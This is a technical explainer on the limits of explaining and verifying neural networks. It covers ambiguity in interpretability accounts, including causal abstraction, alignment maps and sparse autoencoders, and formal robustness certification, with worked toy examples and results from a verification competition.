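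Equally accurate models can also disagree on ordinary cases, because they may make different mistakes. Two binary classifiers that are each right 90% of the time and never wrong on the same case disagree on 20% of cases. A loan applicant in that 20% could be accepted or refused depending on which model the lender used.

Black, Raghavan and Barocas argued in 2022 that when many models are equally accurate, a developer can choose among them for other qualities, such as fairness, without losing accuracy. They also warned that this choice can make decisions about individuals arbitrary. Rudin made a similar case for simplicity by comparing COMPAS with a three-rule model. If the two are equally accurate, a court gains no accuracy by using COMPAS, which nobody outside the company can inspect.

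## Is there only one correct account of the mechanism inside?

Once a lender has chosen one of several equally accurate models, the weights are fixed and an auditor with access can read them. The auditor may then want to know how those weights produce a particular behaviour, such as refusing an applicant. Mechanistic interpretability tries to answer such questions by looking for an algorithm that people can follow and the parts of the network that carry it out. Two auditors can study the same weights and reach incompatible answers that both pass the field's usual tests. This ambiguity differs from the one in parameter identifiability because there is only one set of weights.

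### Circuits and what their parts compute

The parts said to carry out a behaviour form a circuit. Its circuit error is the share of inputs on which the circuit, run by itself, gives a different answer from the whole network:

circuit error = inputs where circuit and network disagree / all inputs tested.

Circuit error depends on the inputs tested. The first neuron of the two-neuron network, treated as a circuit, gives the same classes as the whole network at the four corners of the square, so its circuit error there is 0. Over the whole square, its error is 1/9, as calculated earlier.

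A circuit still needs an interpretation, which assigns a meaning to the activations of its neurons. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) defines an interpretation as a mapping from activations to the values of an algorithm's variables. The mapping is consistent if running the network's next step and then mapping the result always gives the same value as mapping the activations first and then running the algorithm's next step.

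XOR makes a good test case because people can compute it in several ways. It takes two yes/no inputs, A and B, and returns 1 when exactly one of them is 1. This network computes it with three hidden neurons:

p = ReLU(1 − A − B), q = ReLU(1 − 2A − 2B), s = ReLU(A + B)

output = 2 − p − q − s

| A, B | p | q | s | Output | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
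| 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

In one possible account, the network computes "A or B" and "A and B", then gives class 1 when "or" is true and "and" is false. The mapping treats "or" as true when p = 0, and "and" as true when s = 2. On every row of the table, it gives both variables the right values and the algorithm gives the same class as the network, so the mapping is consistent on these inputs.

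Another algorithm fits the table equally well. It gives class 1 when exactly one of "or" and "and" is true. The two algorithms disagree only when "and" is true and "or" is false, and no input produces that combination.

### Swapping values between two runs

Researchers can create such combinations by intervening on the network. Causal abstraction requires a network and an algorithm to respond the same way to matching interventions. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) present it as a theoretical foundation for mechanistic interpretability.

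An interchange intervention uses two inputs, a base and a source. The researcher runs the network on the source and records the activations of the chosen neurons, then runs it on the base with those neurons set to the recorded values. The researcher also runs the algorithm on the base, with the matching variable set to the value it takes on the source. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of base and source pairs for which the network and the algorithm then give the same answer.

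We can test whether s represents "and" by using (0, 0) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. The source run gives s = 2, and putting this value into the base run gives an output of 2 − 1 − 1 − 2 = −2, which is class 0. In the algorithms, the same swap makes "and" true while "or" stays false. The rule "or but not and" then gives class 0, matching the network, while the rule "exactly one of 'or' and 'and'" gives class 1. The swap therefore rules out the second rule, which no ordinary input could do.

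The surviving algorithm agrees with the network on every swap, for all 16 pairs of base and source when "and" is at s and all 16 when "or" is at p. For example, with base (1, 0) and source (0, 0), p becomes 1 and the output falls to 0, as it should when "or" is false.

However, the algorithm also agrees with the network on all 16 pairs when "or" is placed at q. The neurons p and q are not copies of each other, since they differ at inputs such as (0.3, 0), and removing either one changes the class at (0, 0). So the test allows two locations for "A or B" in the network, p and q. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the general point that agreement under interventions does not determine where each variable is represented.

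### Listing every account of a tiny network

Méloux and colleagues measured how common these ambiguities are by training networks small enough for a computer to try every possible circuit. Their main example computes XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They found 85 circuits with zero error and 45,543 consistent interpretations of those circuits, an average of 535.8 per circuit.

They also searched in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that matched its variables. With only two candidate algorithms, they found 159 "perfect minimal mappings", which have perfect interchange accuracy and are not contained in another such mapping. Both algorithms had perfect minimal mappings, so neither the algorithm nor its location was unique.

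Among many networks trained on simple logic gates, each with two hidden layers of equal width, the median number of accounts per network rose steeply with that width.

| Search | Width 2 | Width 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits with interpretations | 38 | 910,000 |
| Mappings from algorithms | 8 | 3,700 |

These medians exclude networks for which the search found no account. The circuit figures are underestimates, because the search covered only circuits that omit more than 30% of the network's components. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one minimal mapping.

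The accounts disagree less than one would expect from the raw counts. For one circuit, Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations. Many differ only in what a gate would do with a combination of values that no input produces, as the two XOR algorithms above do. If we count interpretations as the same when they give every neuron the same value on all four inputs, 6 remain.

Some of the algorithms are also nearly the same. For the same network, the search tried 56 formulas for XOR and found perfect mappings for four. Two, "at least one and not both" and "not (both or neither)", are the same procedure with true and false swapped in the intermediate values, and the other two add a redundant step. Even after these corrections, the accounts still disagree, because two different neurons in that network each qualify as the location of "A or B", just as p and q do.

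Training changed how many accounts fitted a network, but more than one could still fit. Networks that learned several logic gates at once had fewer accounts of each gate, although the decline stopped being significant after four gates. Training to a much lower error slightly reduced the number of algorithms that fitted. Méloux and colleagues also found several accounts in untrained networks that computed a gate by chance.

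They tried one larger network, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its early layers had 128 neurons each, too many for an exhaustive search, but its last hidden layers had only three each. The search found 3,209 valid circuits in that final part. Each can be joined to the whole earlier part, so the full network has at least 3,209 valid circuits. This suggests that more complex data does not solve the problem, though the searched part was still tiny.

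### Alignment maps that fit any algorithm

These searches looked for variables in particular neurons. Larger networks often spread a variable across many neurons, and each neuron may contribute to several variables. To find such variables, researchers use an alignment map φ, an invertible function that rewrites a layer's activations in new coordinates. They replace the value of one new coordinate with its value from another run, convert back to ordinary activations with φ⁻¹, and let the network continue. Distributed alignment search trains φ, usually restricted to rotations, so that the network's outputs after these swaps match those of a proposed algorithm after the corresponding swaps.

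The definition of causal abstraction does not require φ to be a rotation, or even linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if φ can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task can be aligned perfectly with every network that solves it, under these assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
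- At every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables.

Roughly, the map can work as a lookup table. Since every input produces different activations, φ can assign each activation pattern the correct values of the algorithm's variables. After a swap, φ⁻¹ can send the new combination of values to activations that make the network produce the algorithm's answer. The map, rather than the network, may therefore be implementing the algorithm.

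Sutter and colleagues also showed that training can find such maps, even for networks that do not solve the task. They tested Pythia, a family of open language models, on sentences that introduce two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and end with "Kristi gave it to", where the correct next word is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order of the names. With a flexible nonlinear map, this algorithm reached 100% interchange accuracy on Pythia models whose weights were still random.

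A Pythia model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps. The most flexible map gave nearly perfect accuracy at every stage, even before training. The accuracy of linear maps followed the model's real ability much more closely.

Two results limit what these experiments show. On another task, an algorithm that copies its first argument stayed at about 50% accuracy with every type of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect their maps were too small, so a perfect map can exist without anyone finding it. In the language task, the maps worked on new examples but failed when the test used names absent from training. Testing on sufficiently different inputs can therefore expose some false accounts.

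### Are linear maps enough of a restriction?

Researchers usually respond to the theorem by restricting the maps. If networks represent variables linearly, researchers have a reason to use only linear maps, which rule out the lookup-table trick. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody then knew of a nonlinear causal variable in a pretrained large language model, though researchers had found examples in small recurrent networks. Because most searches have used linear methods, the lack of known examples in large language models is only weak evidence that nonlinear variables are rare.

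Linear maps can also produce false accounts. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a map can connect two directions in a network's activations that the network does not connect. One direction separates the inputs into two groups, and the other changes the output.

For example, suppose a hidden layer has a coordinate g for the gender of a sentence's subject, −1 for masculine and 1 for feminine, and nothing later in the network uses g. Another coordinate, v, makes the verb singular when negative and plural when positive. Every subject is singular, so v = −1. Now change to the coordinates

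z1 = g and z2 = v − g.

A sentence about a man has z1 = −1 and z2 = 0, and a sentence about a woman has z1 = 1. If we run the model on the man's sentence but replace z1 with the woman's value and leave z2 alone, converting back to the original coordinates gives g = 1 and v = z1 + z2 = 1, so the verb becomes plural. Gender appears to control the verb only because the change of coordinates tied v to g.

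Sutter, Yao and colleagues proved that an invertible linear map can always make such a connection when the two groups are far enough apart and tightly clustered. They proved a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions. In a Pythia model with a billion parameters, they trained a map that made the subject's gender appear to determine whether the verb was singular or plural.

That algorithm is implausible for English, so they also tested a plausible one, carrying in addition. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens. If a language model does the same, replacing its "carry" variable with the value from 18 + 11, where there is nothing to carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find this variable in Llama 3.1 8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model. A rotation followed by a linear map on two coordinates produced the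 expected changes with high accuracy.

But the model hardly seems to use those two coordinates for addition. Removing them lowered its accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, and removing random pairs of coordinates left it at about 99.1%. This is strong evidence against the carry account, though not conclusive, because language models sometimes compensate for a missing part.

Some researchers look for further restrictions. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses linear maps that cannot lengthen any vector, but acknowledges that a given network and algorithm can be aligned in more than one way. *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability* proposes testing only algorithms that linguistic theory already supports. This restriction would exclude the link between gender and verb number, but not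 the carry variable, because arithmetic gives good reasons to expect one.

### Accounts of networks that have learned nothing

A more general check is to run the same analysis on a network that cannot contain the proposed mechanism. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), which shares three authors with the exhaustive search, is named after a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people. The researchers deliberately left out a correction for making thousands of comparisons, so standard analysis found brain activity that appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs.

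The paper recommends comparing a trained network with versions whose weights are random. Suppose a method gives the trained network some score, and N random networks receive scores of their own. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (N + 1).

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so even a small comparison can reach the usual 5% threshold.

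The paper applied this test to probes, which are simple models trained to predict a property of the input from a network's activations. It used 100 random versions of BERT, an older language model, and 100 of a small Pythia model.

| Property | Model | Layers that beat the random networks |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive | BERT | None |
| Parts of speech | BERT | Middle layers only |
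| Where a named place is | Pythia | Final layers |

Every layer of BERT predicted the sentiment of reviews better than guessing, which would have looked like a discovery if compared only with chance. Random networks also did well because the words carry much of the information, and some of it survives random processing. The place test kept Pythia's trained word representations and randomised only the later layers. Those representations alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and the trained layers added a little more.

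These results show that a successful probe is poor evidence that the network computed the property, but they do not show that BERT lacks information about sentiment. We cannot use a comparison with random networks to decide between two accounts of a trained network if both pass it.

### Do sparse autoencoders find the same features twice?

A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites another network's activations as combinations of a few "features" from a large learned dictionary. Researchers often label these features, for example with a topic or a grammatical role, and build circuits from them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports a 2025 finding by Heap and colleagues that sparse autoencoders also produce apparently interpretable features when the language model's weights are random.

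The features also depend on the autoencoder's random starting point. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the same activations from Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed. With dictionaries of about 131,000 features, only about 30% appeared under different seeds. Autoencoders with an older design were more consistent.

Song and colleagues (2025) argued that better design choices can make the features much more reproducible, and reported an average correlation of 0.80 between matched features from separate runs on language model activations. The two figures use different measures, so they do not directly conflict. Features that reappear in every run are more likely to reflect something in the language model itself. But a feature that appears in only one run could still be real, because a dictionary of limited size may leave out different features each time.

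### Does there need to be one account?

Some researchers hold that a network implements a particular algorithm and interpretability should find it. On this view, incompatible accounts mean that the investigation is unfinished. The XOR network gives this view some support, because its competing accounts lead to different predictions. If an account places "or" only at p and treats q as unused, changing q should have no effect. But setting q = 1 in the run on (1, 0) lowers the output to 0 and changes the class.

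Others judge an account by whether it helps people predict or control the network. Méloux and colleagues compare this with the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. Someone who only wants to switch "or" on and off in the XOR network can use either p or q and get the same results.

Whether this is enough depends on what kind of control someone needs. The two coordinates in Llama 3.1 8B let researchers change the answers to sums, but deleting them would have done almost nothing to stop the model from carrying digits. The flexible maps that failed on new names were not reliable even for prediction. A practical standard therefore still needs tests on new inputs and tests of the interventions people plan to use.

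Stricter tests can reduce the number of acceptable accounts. For the XOR network, we can also require that neurons left out of an account have no effect on the answer. This rules out the accounts that locate "or" in p alone or q alone, while the account that locates it in p and q together passes this test and all 16 swaps. Méloux and colleagues point out that full causal abstraction requires an account of every part of the network, while interchange accuracy as researchers commonly measure it does not.

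Choosing the simplest account is less effective than intervening on the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example in which two internal nodes each copy a yes/no input, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. Either node alone is enough to reproduce the network's behaviour, so there are two smallest circuits, and simplicity gives no reason to choose one over the other. Setting either node to 1 when the input is 0 changes the output to 1, which contradicts any account that leaves that node out, so only the circuit with both nodes is consistent with these interventions.

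If at least one account answers every question correctly, asking more questions can rule out other accounts but cannot add new ones. The right question was obvious in this example, but in a large network nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the remaining accounts. The paper recommends reporting all the accounts that fit, instead of presenting one as the only possibility. Even a proof that a circuit matches the network on a range of inputs would not rule out other circuits that also match it.

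### From toy networks to language models

The large counts come from networks with a handful of neurons and two yes/no inputs, so we cannot infer from them how many accounts a language model has. Training the small networks on multiple tasks at once reduced the number of accounts, and language models learn many tasks. They also process a huge variety of inputs, each of which could rule out a false account. But the number of accounts grew quickly with width, and language models are far wider.

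Language models also have redundancy that makes several circuits possible. In the "hydra effect", removing a part that seemed important barely changes a model's behaviour because other parts compensate. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the ambiguity to disappear in larger models should explain why.

The experiments on Pythia and Llama are more direct evidence than the counts because they show that current methods can accept doubtful accounts of real language models with up to eight billion parameters. They do not show that any particular published circuit is wrong. Still, many papers refer to "the circuit" for a task after finding one that works, and searching exhaustively for alternatives is not feasible in models of that size.

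## What does it take to prove that an output is stable?

A network is robust within radius r at an input x if every allowed input within distance r of x gets the same class as x. Proving this doesn't require explaining the mechanism behind the output, because robustness depends only on the function the network computes. Two auditors who disagree about the network's circuits can still agree about its robustness, as long as they use the same distance measure and the same set of allowed inputs.

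### Which changes count as small?

The two-neuron network gives class 1 exactly when 2x1 + x2 > 1 and x1 > 1/3. In the maximum norm, the distance between two inputs is the largest change in any single feature. Lowering both features of (1, 0.5) by r gives

2(1 − r) + (0.5 − r) = 2.5 − 3r,

which falls to 1 when r = 0.5. No other change of that size lowers 2x1 + x2 as far, and bringing x1 down to 1/3 would take a change of 2/3. The nearest input in class 0 is therefore (0.5, 0), and the safe radius is 0.5. The network is robust within every smaller radius, but not within 0.5 itself.

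At (0.5, 0.1), the same calculation gives 1.1 − 3r, which falls to 1 when r = 1/30. Both inputs are in class 1, but one is fifteen times as far from a change of class as the other.

The radius also depends on the norm.

| Distance | Safe radius at (1, 0.5) | Safe radius at (0.5, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change in any feature (maximum norm) | 0.5 | 0.033 |
| Straight-line distance (Euclidean norm) | 0.667 | 0.045 |
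| Sum of the changes | 0.667 | 0.05 |

In the Euclidean norm, the class 0 input nearest to (1, 0.5) is instead (1/3, 0.5), so the choice of norm affects which change is most dangerous as well as how large it is. The norms differ much more for images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so changing each by ε moves the image a Euclidean distance of about 55ε.

Restricting the allowed inputs can increase the safe radius but never reduce it. If x2 were a sensor reading that never fell below 0.3, the input (0.5, 0) could not occur, and the safe radius at (1, 0.5) in the maximum norm would rise to 0.65.

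Broader definitions of robustness don't specify which inputs they cover. Wang, Ai and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition*, quote an international standard that defines robustness as how well a system maintains its performance under any circumstances. Proving this would require first specifying the circumstances. The survey also distinguishes deliberate attacks from ordinary corruption, such as blur, snow or a change in brightness. A slight rotation can change many pixels by a large amount, so a proof for small changes to each pixel usually doesn't cover rotations.

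Some proofs use a more realistic set of changes. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which the network must keep recognising the same object when a camera moves a tiny distance inside a room, such as a hundred-thousandth of a metre.

### Why a failed attack is not a proof

An attack searches for an adversarial example. If it finds one at distance d, the safe radius is at most d, but if it finds none, it gives no bound on the radius. A proof that the network is robust within r shows that the safe radius is at least r. Wang and colleagues therefore describe attacks as giving upper bounds and formal verification as giving lower bounds.

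Suppose someone tests the two-neuron network on random inputs within a radius of 0.51 of (1, 0.5). The inputs in class 0 form a triangle around (0.5, 0) that covers about 1/5,100 of the region. A thousand random inputs would all miss it 82% of the time.

Projected gradient descent, a standard attack, is much more efficient. It repeatedly moves the input in the direction that changes the output fastest, while keeping it within the permitted distance. Starting from (1, 0.5), this leads straight to the triangle. But at (0, 0), which is in class 0, no small change increases f, so the attack has no direction to follow. With a radius of 0.4, it could stay at (0, 0) and find no adversarial example, although (0.4, 0.4) is in class 1. Restarting from random points would help here, but however many restarts fail, they don't prove that no adversarial example exists.

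SoundnessBench, one of the competition's benchmarks, tests verifiers on this difficulty. It contains deliberately planted counterexamples that standard attacks struggle to find, so a verifier that treats a failed attack as evidence of robustness will certify some false properties.

A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false property, and complete if it always reaches an answer given enough time. The next three methods are sound, but only the last is complete.

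### Limiting how fast the output can change

One way to certify robustness is to bound how fast f can change. The slope of the two-neuron network can change only where a neuron turns on or off.

| Neurons on | Slope in x1 | Slope in x2 | Largest change in f per unit of distance (maximum norm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First only | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Second only | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Both | 3 | 0 | 3 |

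If each feature moves by at most r, f changes by at most 3r. The number 3 is the network's Lipschitz constant in the maximum norm. Since f(1, 0.5) = 1.5, the output stays positive for every r below

1.5 / 3 = 0.5.

At (0.5, 0.1), where f = 0.1, the bound is 0.1/3 = 1/30. Both bounds equal the true radius, because f falls at the maximum rate all the way to the nearest input in class 0. At other inputs, the bound can be smaller than the true radius. For example, at (0, 0), f = 0, so the bound is 0, but the true radius is 1/3.

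For a large network, finding the exact constant would mean examining a huge number of regions. A quicker method limits how much each layer can amplify a change, then multiplies these limits. In the two-neuron network, the total entering a neuron changes by at most 3r, and the output adds or subtracts two neurons, so f changes by at most 6r. This certifies a radius of only 0.25 at (1, 0.5), half the true value. The overestimates multiply from layer to layer, and they can also change when the weights are rescaled in a way that leaves f unchanged.

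A Lipschitz limit also reduces the search to finitely many inputs, as it did for the direct queries of Bilodeau and colleagues. Kwiatkowska and Zhang describe a version for images as a game in which one player chooses a feature of the image and the other changes it. The search gives upper and lower bounds on the safe radius, and these bounds get closer together as the search continues.

### Passing ranges through the network

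Interval propagation calculates the range of values each neuron could take. At (1, 0.5) with radius 0.45, x1 lies between 0.55 and 1, and x2 lies between 0.05 and 0.95.

- The first neuron receives at least 2 × 0.55 + 0.05 − 1 = 0.15, so it outputs at least 0.15.
- The second neuron receives at most 0.95 − 0.55 = 0.4, so it outputs at most 0.4.
- The network's output is therefore at least 0.15 − 0.4 = −0.25.

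This bound is correct, but it doesn't certify the class, because −0.25 is below zero. The true minimum is 0.15, at (0.55, 0.05). Interval propagation misses it because it combines the first neuron's lowest value, which needs x2 = 0.05, with the second neuron's highest value, which needs x2 = 0.95. No single input produces both. For this input, the method certifies every radius below 0.4 and none above.

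Better methods keep track of how each neuron depends on the input. Kwiatkowska and Zhang explain the usual way to do this for ReLU. If a neuron is always on or always off in the region, its output is an exact linear function of what it receives. If it could be either, and it receives a value z between l and u, then its output lies below a straight line:

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l).

In the example, the first neuron is always on. The second receives z = x2 − x1, which lies between −0.95 and 0.4, so its output is at most 0.296(x2 − x1 + 0.95). Subtracting this from 2x1 + x2 − 1 gives a lower bound on f that is linear in x1 and x2:

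f ≥ 2.296x1 + 0.704x2 − 1.281.

The smallest value of the right-hand side in the region is about 0.017, at (0.55, 0.05). This is above zero, so the class is certain throughout the region. The calculation is hardly longer than interval propagation, which failed to prove this.

### Splitting into cases

At radius 0.48, even the linear bound fails, because it gives −0.09 while the true minimum is 0.06. A complete verifier then splits the problem according to whether the undecided neuron is on or off.

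If the second neuron is off, f = 2x1 + x2 − 1, which is at least 2 × 0.52 + 0.02 − 1 = 0.06. If it is on, f = 3x1 − 1, which is at least 0.56. The output is positive in both cases, so the network is robust within 0.48. At radius 0.5, the same search returns (0.5, 0) as a counterexample.

Each case is a linear program, which computers solve quickly, but a hundred undecided neurons have about 10^30 combinations of on and off. Branch and bound reduces the work by calculating a linear bound for each case before splitting it further. If the bound proves the property, the verifier can skip all of that case's subdivisions. According to Ladner and colleagues, the best verifiers in the competition combine branch and bound with linear bounds computed on graphics processors.

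### Adding noise and taking a vote

Randomised smoothing makes certificates easier to obtain by replacing the original classifier with a smoothed classifier. The smoothed classifier adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every feature, runs the original network on many noisy copies of the input, and returns the most common class.

Suppose noisy copies of x get class 1 with probability p, where p is above one half. Moving x also moves the cloud of noisy copies, and class 1 loses its majority once the move has taken enough of the cloud into other classes. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, implies that this happens soonest when the class boundary is straight and perpendicular to the move. In that case, the boundary lies at distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from x, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The smoothed classifier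 therefore keeps its class within the Euclidean radius

R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

For the two-neuron network at (1, 0.5) with σ = 0.25, the network assigns class 1 to about 99.4% of noisy copies, which gives a radius of about 0.63. Some copies fall outside the square, but the formula for f still applies there. The original network's Euclidean radius at this input is 0.667.

The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, which can disagree with the original. At (0.35, 0.35), for example, f = 0.05 and the original class is 1, but only about 46% of noisy copies get class 1, so the smoothed class is 0.

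In practice nobody knows p exactly, so a program estimates it by sampling. If all 10,000 noisy copies get the same class, p is above 0.9993 with 99.9% confidence, and R is about 3.2σ. With 100,000 copies, all in the same class, R rises only to about 3.8σ. More noise gives a larger radius for the same p, but it also hides more of the input, so the smoothed classifier becomes less accurate.

Smoothing uses only the network's inputs and outputs, so it can handle networks too large for the other methods, but it requires enough compute to run the network thousands of times for each prediction.

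### How hard is an exact answer?

Exact verification of ReLU networks is co-NP-complete for real-valued inputs, as it is for the binary inputs discussed earlier. If the output is not stable, there is still a short proof, which lists the neurons that are on so that a linear program can find a counterexample.

To show that the problem is hard, researchers turn logical formulas into networks. The formulas join clauses such as "a or b or not c" with "and", and the question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies every clause. The preprint *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) gives a compact version of this translation. Each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and the output counts the satisfied clauses. Rounding inputs that lie between 0 and 1 never lowers the output.

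A formula with m clauses is therefore unsatisfiable if and only if the output never exceeds m − 1. A verifier that could always prove such bounds quickly could determine just as quickly whether any such formula is satisfiable, which most computer scientists believe is impossible. The competition uses a similar translation of 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable formulas to look for bugs in verifiers.

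Detecting a backdoor is harder still. A backdoored network behaves normally until an image contains a particular patch, which makes the network output one class whatever the rest of the image shows. Checking for one means deciding whether some patch works for every image. Wurm proved that this problem is Sigma-2-complete for ReLU networks when each pixel of the patch must come from a finite list of values. So unless a widely held belief in complexity theory is false, no method can always detect backdoors with a reasonable number of calls to a robustness verifier.

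### Which networks can verifiers handle?

The verification competition has run every year since 2020. Each case gives the verifiers a network, a property and a time limit. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150.

The competition has grown more in the variety of its problems than in the size of its networks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports that eight teams submitted verifiers for 25 benchmarks. In 2026, eleven teams entered 13 verifiers for 30 benchmarks. The largest network in both years was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. A new file format in 2026 allows more complex properties, including ones that compare several networks.

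VGG-16 is unusually large for the competition, and some of its 18 cases change only one pixel. The networks for the more detailed image collections CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet have 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters. A set of networks for aircraft collision avoidance have only 300 neurons and five inputs each, but the properties to be proved cover whole ranges of flight conditions. The vision transformers, which use the same basic architecture as language models, have at most 76,000 parameters and three layers. Their designers kept them small because transformers are difficult to verify.

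The winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 cases (94%) in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The organisers and participants chose networks that verifiers had some chance of handling and removed many easy cases, so this rate does not estimate how often verification works in general.

SuperSimple, a deliberately basic verifier, runs an attack and then tries linear bounds, without case-splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples, nearly as many as the winner, but only 544 proofs, which shows how much case-splitting contributes. Vibecheck, which came second with 3,108 cases solved, was built in two months with Anthropic's coding assistant Claude Code.

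Even a sound method can give wrong answers if the program has bugs or makes rounding errors. The 2026 results list 94 incorrect answers or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one for α,β-CROWN. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but people usually have to trust the verifier when it reports that none exists. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

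### How much accuracy does robustness cost?

Certified training makes networks easier to verify by penalising them when bounds like those above fail to guarantee the right class near a training example. Ladner and colleagues give results for six networks trained this way. Certified accuracy is the percentage of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which α,β-CROWN proved robustness within 1,000 seconds. The radius is the largest permitted change in any colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255.

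| Images and radius | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

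Training for a radius of 8 instead of 2 lowers ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than 26 percentage points. Even at a radius of 2, where most people would not notice the change to the image, a third of the images have no certificate.

The wide network has lower certified accuracy in the first two rows, but we can't conclude that it is less robust. If every unresolved image turned out to be robust, the figure would be about 73% for the standard network and 75% for the wide one. The wide network may be harder to verify.

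### What can be certified for language models?

Text does not fit these definitions easily, because a word cannot change by a small numerical amount such as 0.01. A proof that an output is stable when synonyms are swapped in has to cover combinations of whole words. If each of 20 words has five possible replacements, there are more than 10^15 versions of the sentence. A chatbot's answer is also not a single class, and a property such as "never gives harmful medical advice" has no agreed mathematical definition.

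The 2026 competition included one benchmark based on sentences, safeNLP. The language model Sentence-BERT turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a separate classifier with 30 inputs and 128 hidden neurons sorts these lists into two classes. One version recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, and another handles medical questions.

To build each test, the designers made several versions of a sentence by changing characters or words, or by having another language model rephrase it. They then took the smallest box containing the numbers that represent these versions. The verifier has to prove that the small classifier gives the right class everywhere in the box.

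Such a proof covers infinitely many lists of numbers, but it may not cover every rephrasing, because a new version of the sentence could fall outside the box. It also does not cover how Sentence-BERT turns sentences into numbers. These certificates therefore apply to a filter with about 4,000 parameters that could screen a chatbot's inputs, not to the chatbot itself. Research on larger models has begun, and Ladner and colleagues cite a 2026 preprint, *ZonoGPT*, whose stated aim is to work towards verifying large GPT models.

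### Stable networks that training may not find

For some problems, stable and accurate networks exist but ordinary training cannot produce them. *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić, 2025) proved this for ReLU networks whose architecture stays fixed while the amount of data grows.

As a simplified example, suppose the correct class depends only on x1 and alternates between 0 and 1 across a thousand narrow bands, too many for a small network to represent. Suppose also that, in all the available data, x2 is 0 for class 0 and 0.000001 for class 1. A small network can then classify every training and test example correctly by using x2, but changing x2 by 0.000001 changes its answer even though the correct class stays the same. A larger network could ignore x2 and represent the bands, which would make it stable as well as accurate.

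The theorem concerns certain classification problems and an architecture with hidden layers of N1, N2, … neurons. It applies when the total number n of training and test examples satisfies

n ≥ C × max{p⁻³, q^(3/2) × [(N1 + 1)(N2 + 1)…]^(3/2)},

where C is a constant. With probability above 1 − p, some network with this architecture then classifies every example correctly. But every network with this architecture gives wrong outputs very close to at least q of the examples, after a change to at most two features. This change can be smaller than any limit chosen in advance, although the distribution of the data depends on that limit. A third part of the theorem guarantees that a network of some other size is correct at every example and throughout a small region around each one.

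Bastounis and colleagues conclude that neither more data nor adversarial training, which trains a network on examples altered to fool it, can solve the problem if the architecture stays fixed. This follows directly for the problems in the theorem, because the result covers every network with that architecture, however it was trained.

It is much less clear that the theorem explains the adversarial examples found in practice. Developers can choose a larger network when they have more data, and the theorem may then no longer apply. The guaranteed number of unstable examples also grows more slowly than the dataset. With 1,000 times as much data, the guaranteed number rises by a factor of 100, so the guaranteed share falls by a factor of 10.

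The guaranteed stable network may not be very stable either. Its radius is (Cn′)⁻⁴, where n′ is the number of training or test examples, whichever is larger, divided by p. If C were 1, p were 0.01 and the larger set had 10,000 examples, the radius would be 10⁻²⁴, far too small to matter for an image. The theorem proves that problems of this kind exist, but not that image recognition is one of them. The certified networks in the table above are robust at many of their test images.

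A second theorem, by Bastounis and colleagues, shows that an algorithm can fail to find a network that is known to exist. The theorem covers algorithms that can read the training data to any number of digits but never exactly. For any such algorithm, even a randomized one, there are training sets for which a nearly optimal network exists but the algorithm cannot compute that network's outputs with probability better than one half.

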